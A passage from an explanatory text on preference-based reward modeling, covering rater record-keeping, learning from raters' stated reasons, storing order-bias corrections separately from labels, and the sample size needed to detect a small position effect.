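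| The rater's reason for her choice | Deciding which order effects to ask about |

Session records can show when a rater was tired or upset, so raters should know what the designer keeps and why. Codes can replace names for everything in the table.

Two recent methods collect people's reasons along with their preferences. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model predicts which clip a person will prefer and what reason they will give. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also learns from comparisons with stated reasons. Both methods add up rewards for separate steps, so neither could represent "it asked before taking the ladder" unless the state showed whether the robot had asked. But a designer who reads that reason in fifty labels knows what to add to the state. Reasons are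 less useful for position effects, because people who favour one position rarely know they do.

The designer should store corrections separately from the labels. If she keeps the original choices and records a correction β of 0.13, others can later change β to 0.3 or remove it. If she instead deletes or reverses labels to even out the slots, nobody can recover the originals. She should also keep any correction for a preference about endings separate, and record its size, the evidence for it and who approved it.

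She also needs enough data to detect the effect. With randomised slots and evenly matched answers, a β of 0.13 means raters choose the second answer 53.3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual 5% threshold, she needs about 1,800 comparisons that don't end in a tie. A pilot with 100 would probably miss the effect, so a null result wouldn't show that order doesn't matter.

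Finally, she can keep a list of cases where the corrected and uncorrected reward models lead to different behaviour. The holidays of 6, 6 and 6 and of 2, 4 and 9 would be on it, but most pairs of plans probably wouldn't. If customers later say how they want the assistant to treat endings, or new evidence shows that they misremember their holidays, she should look at these bookings again.
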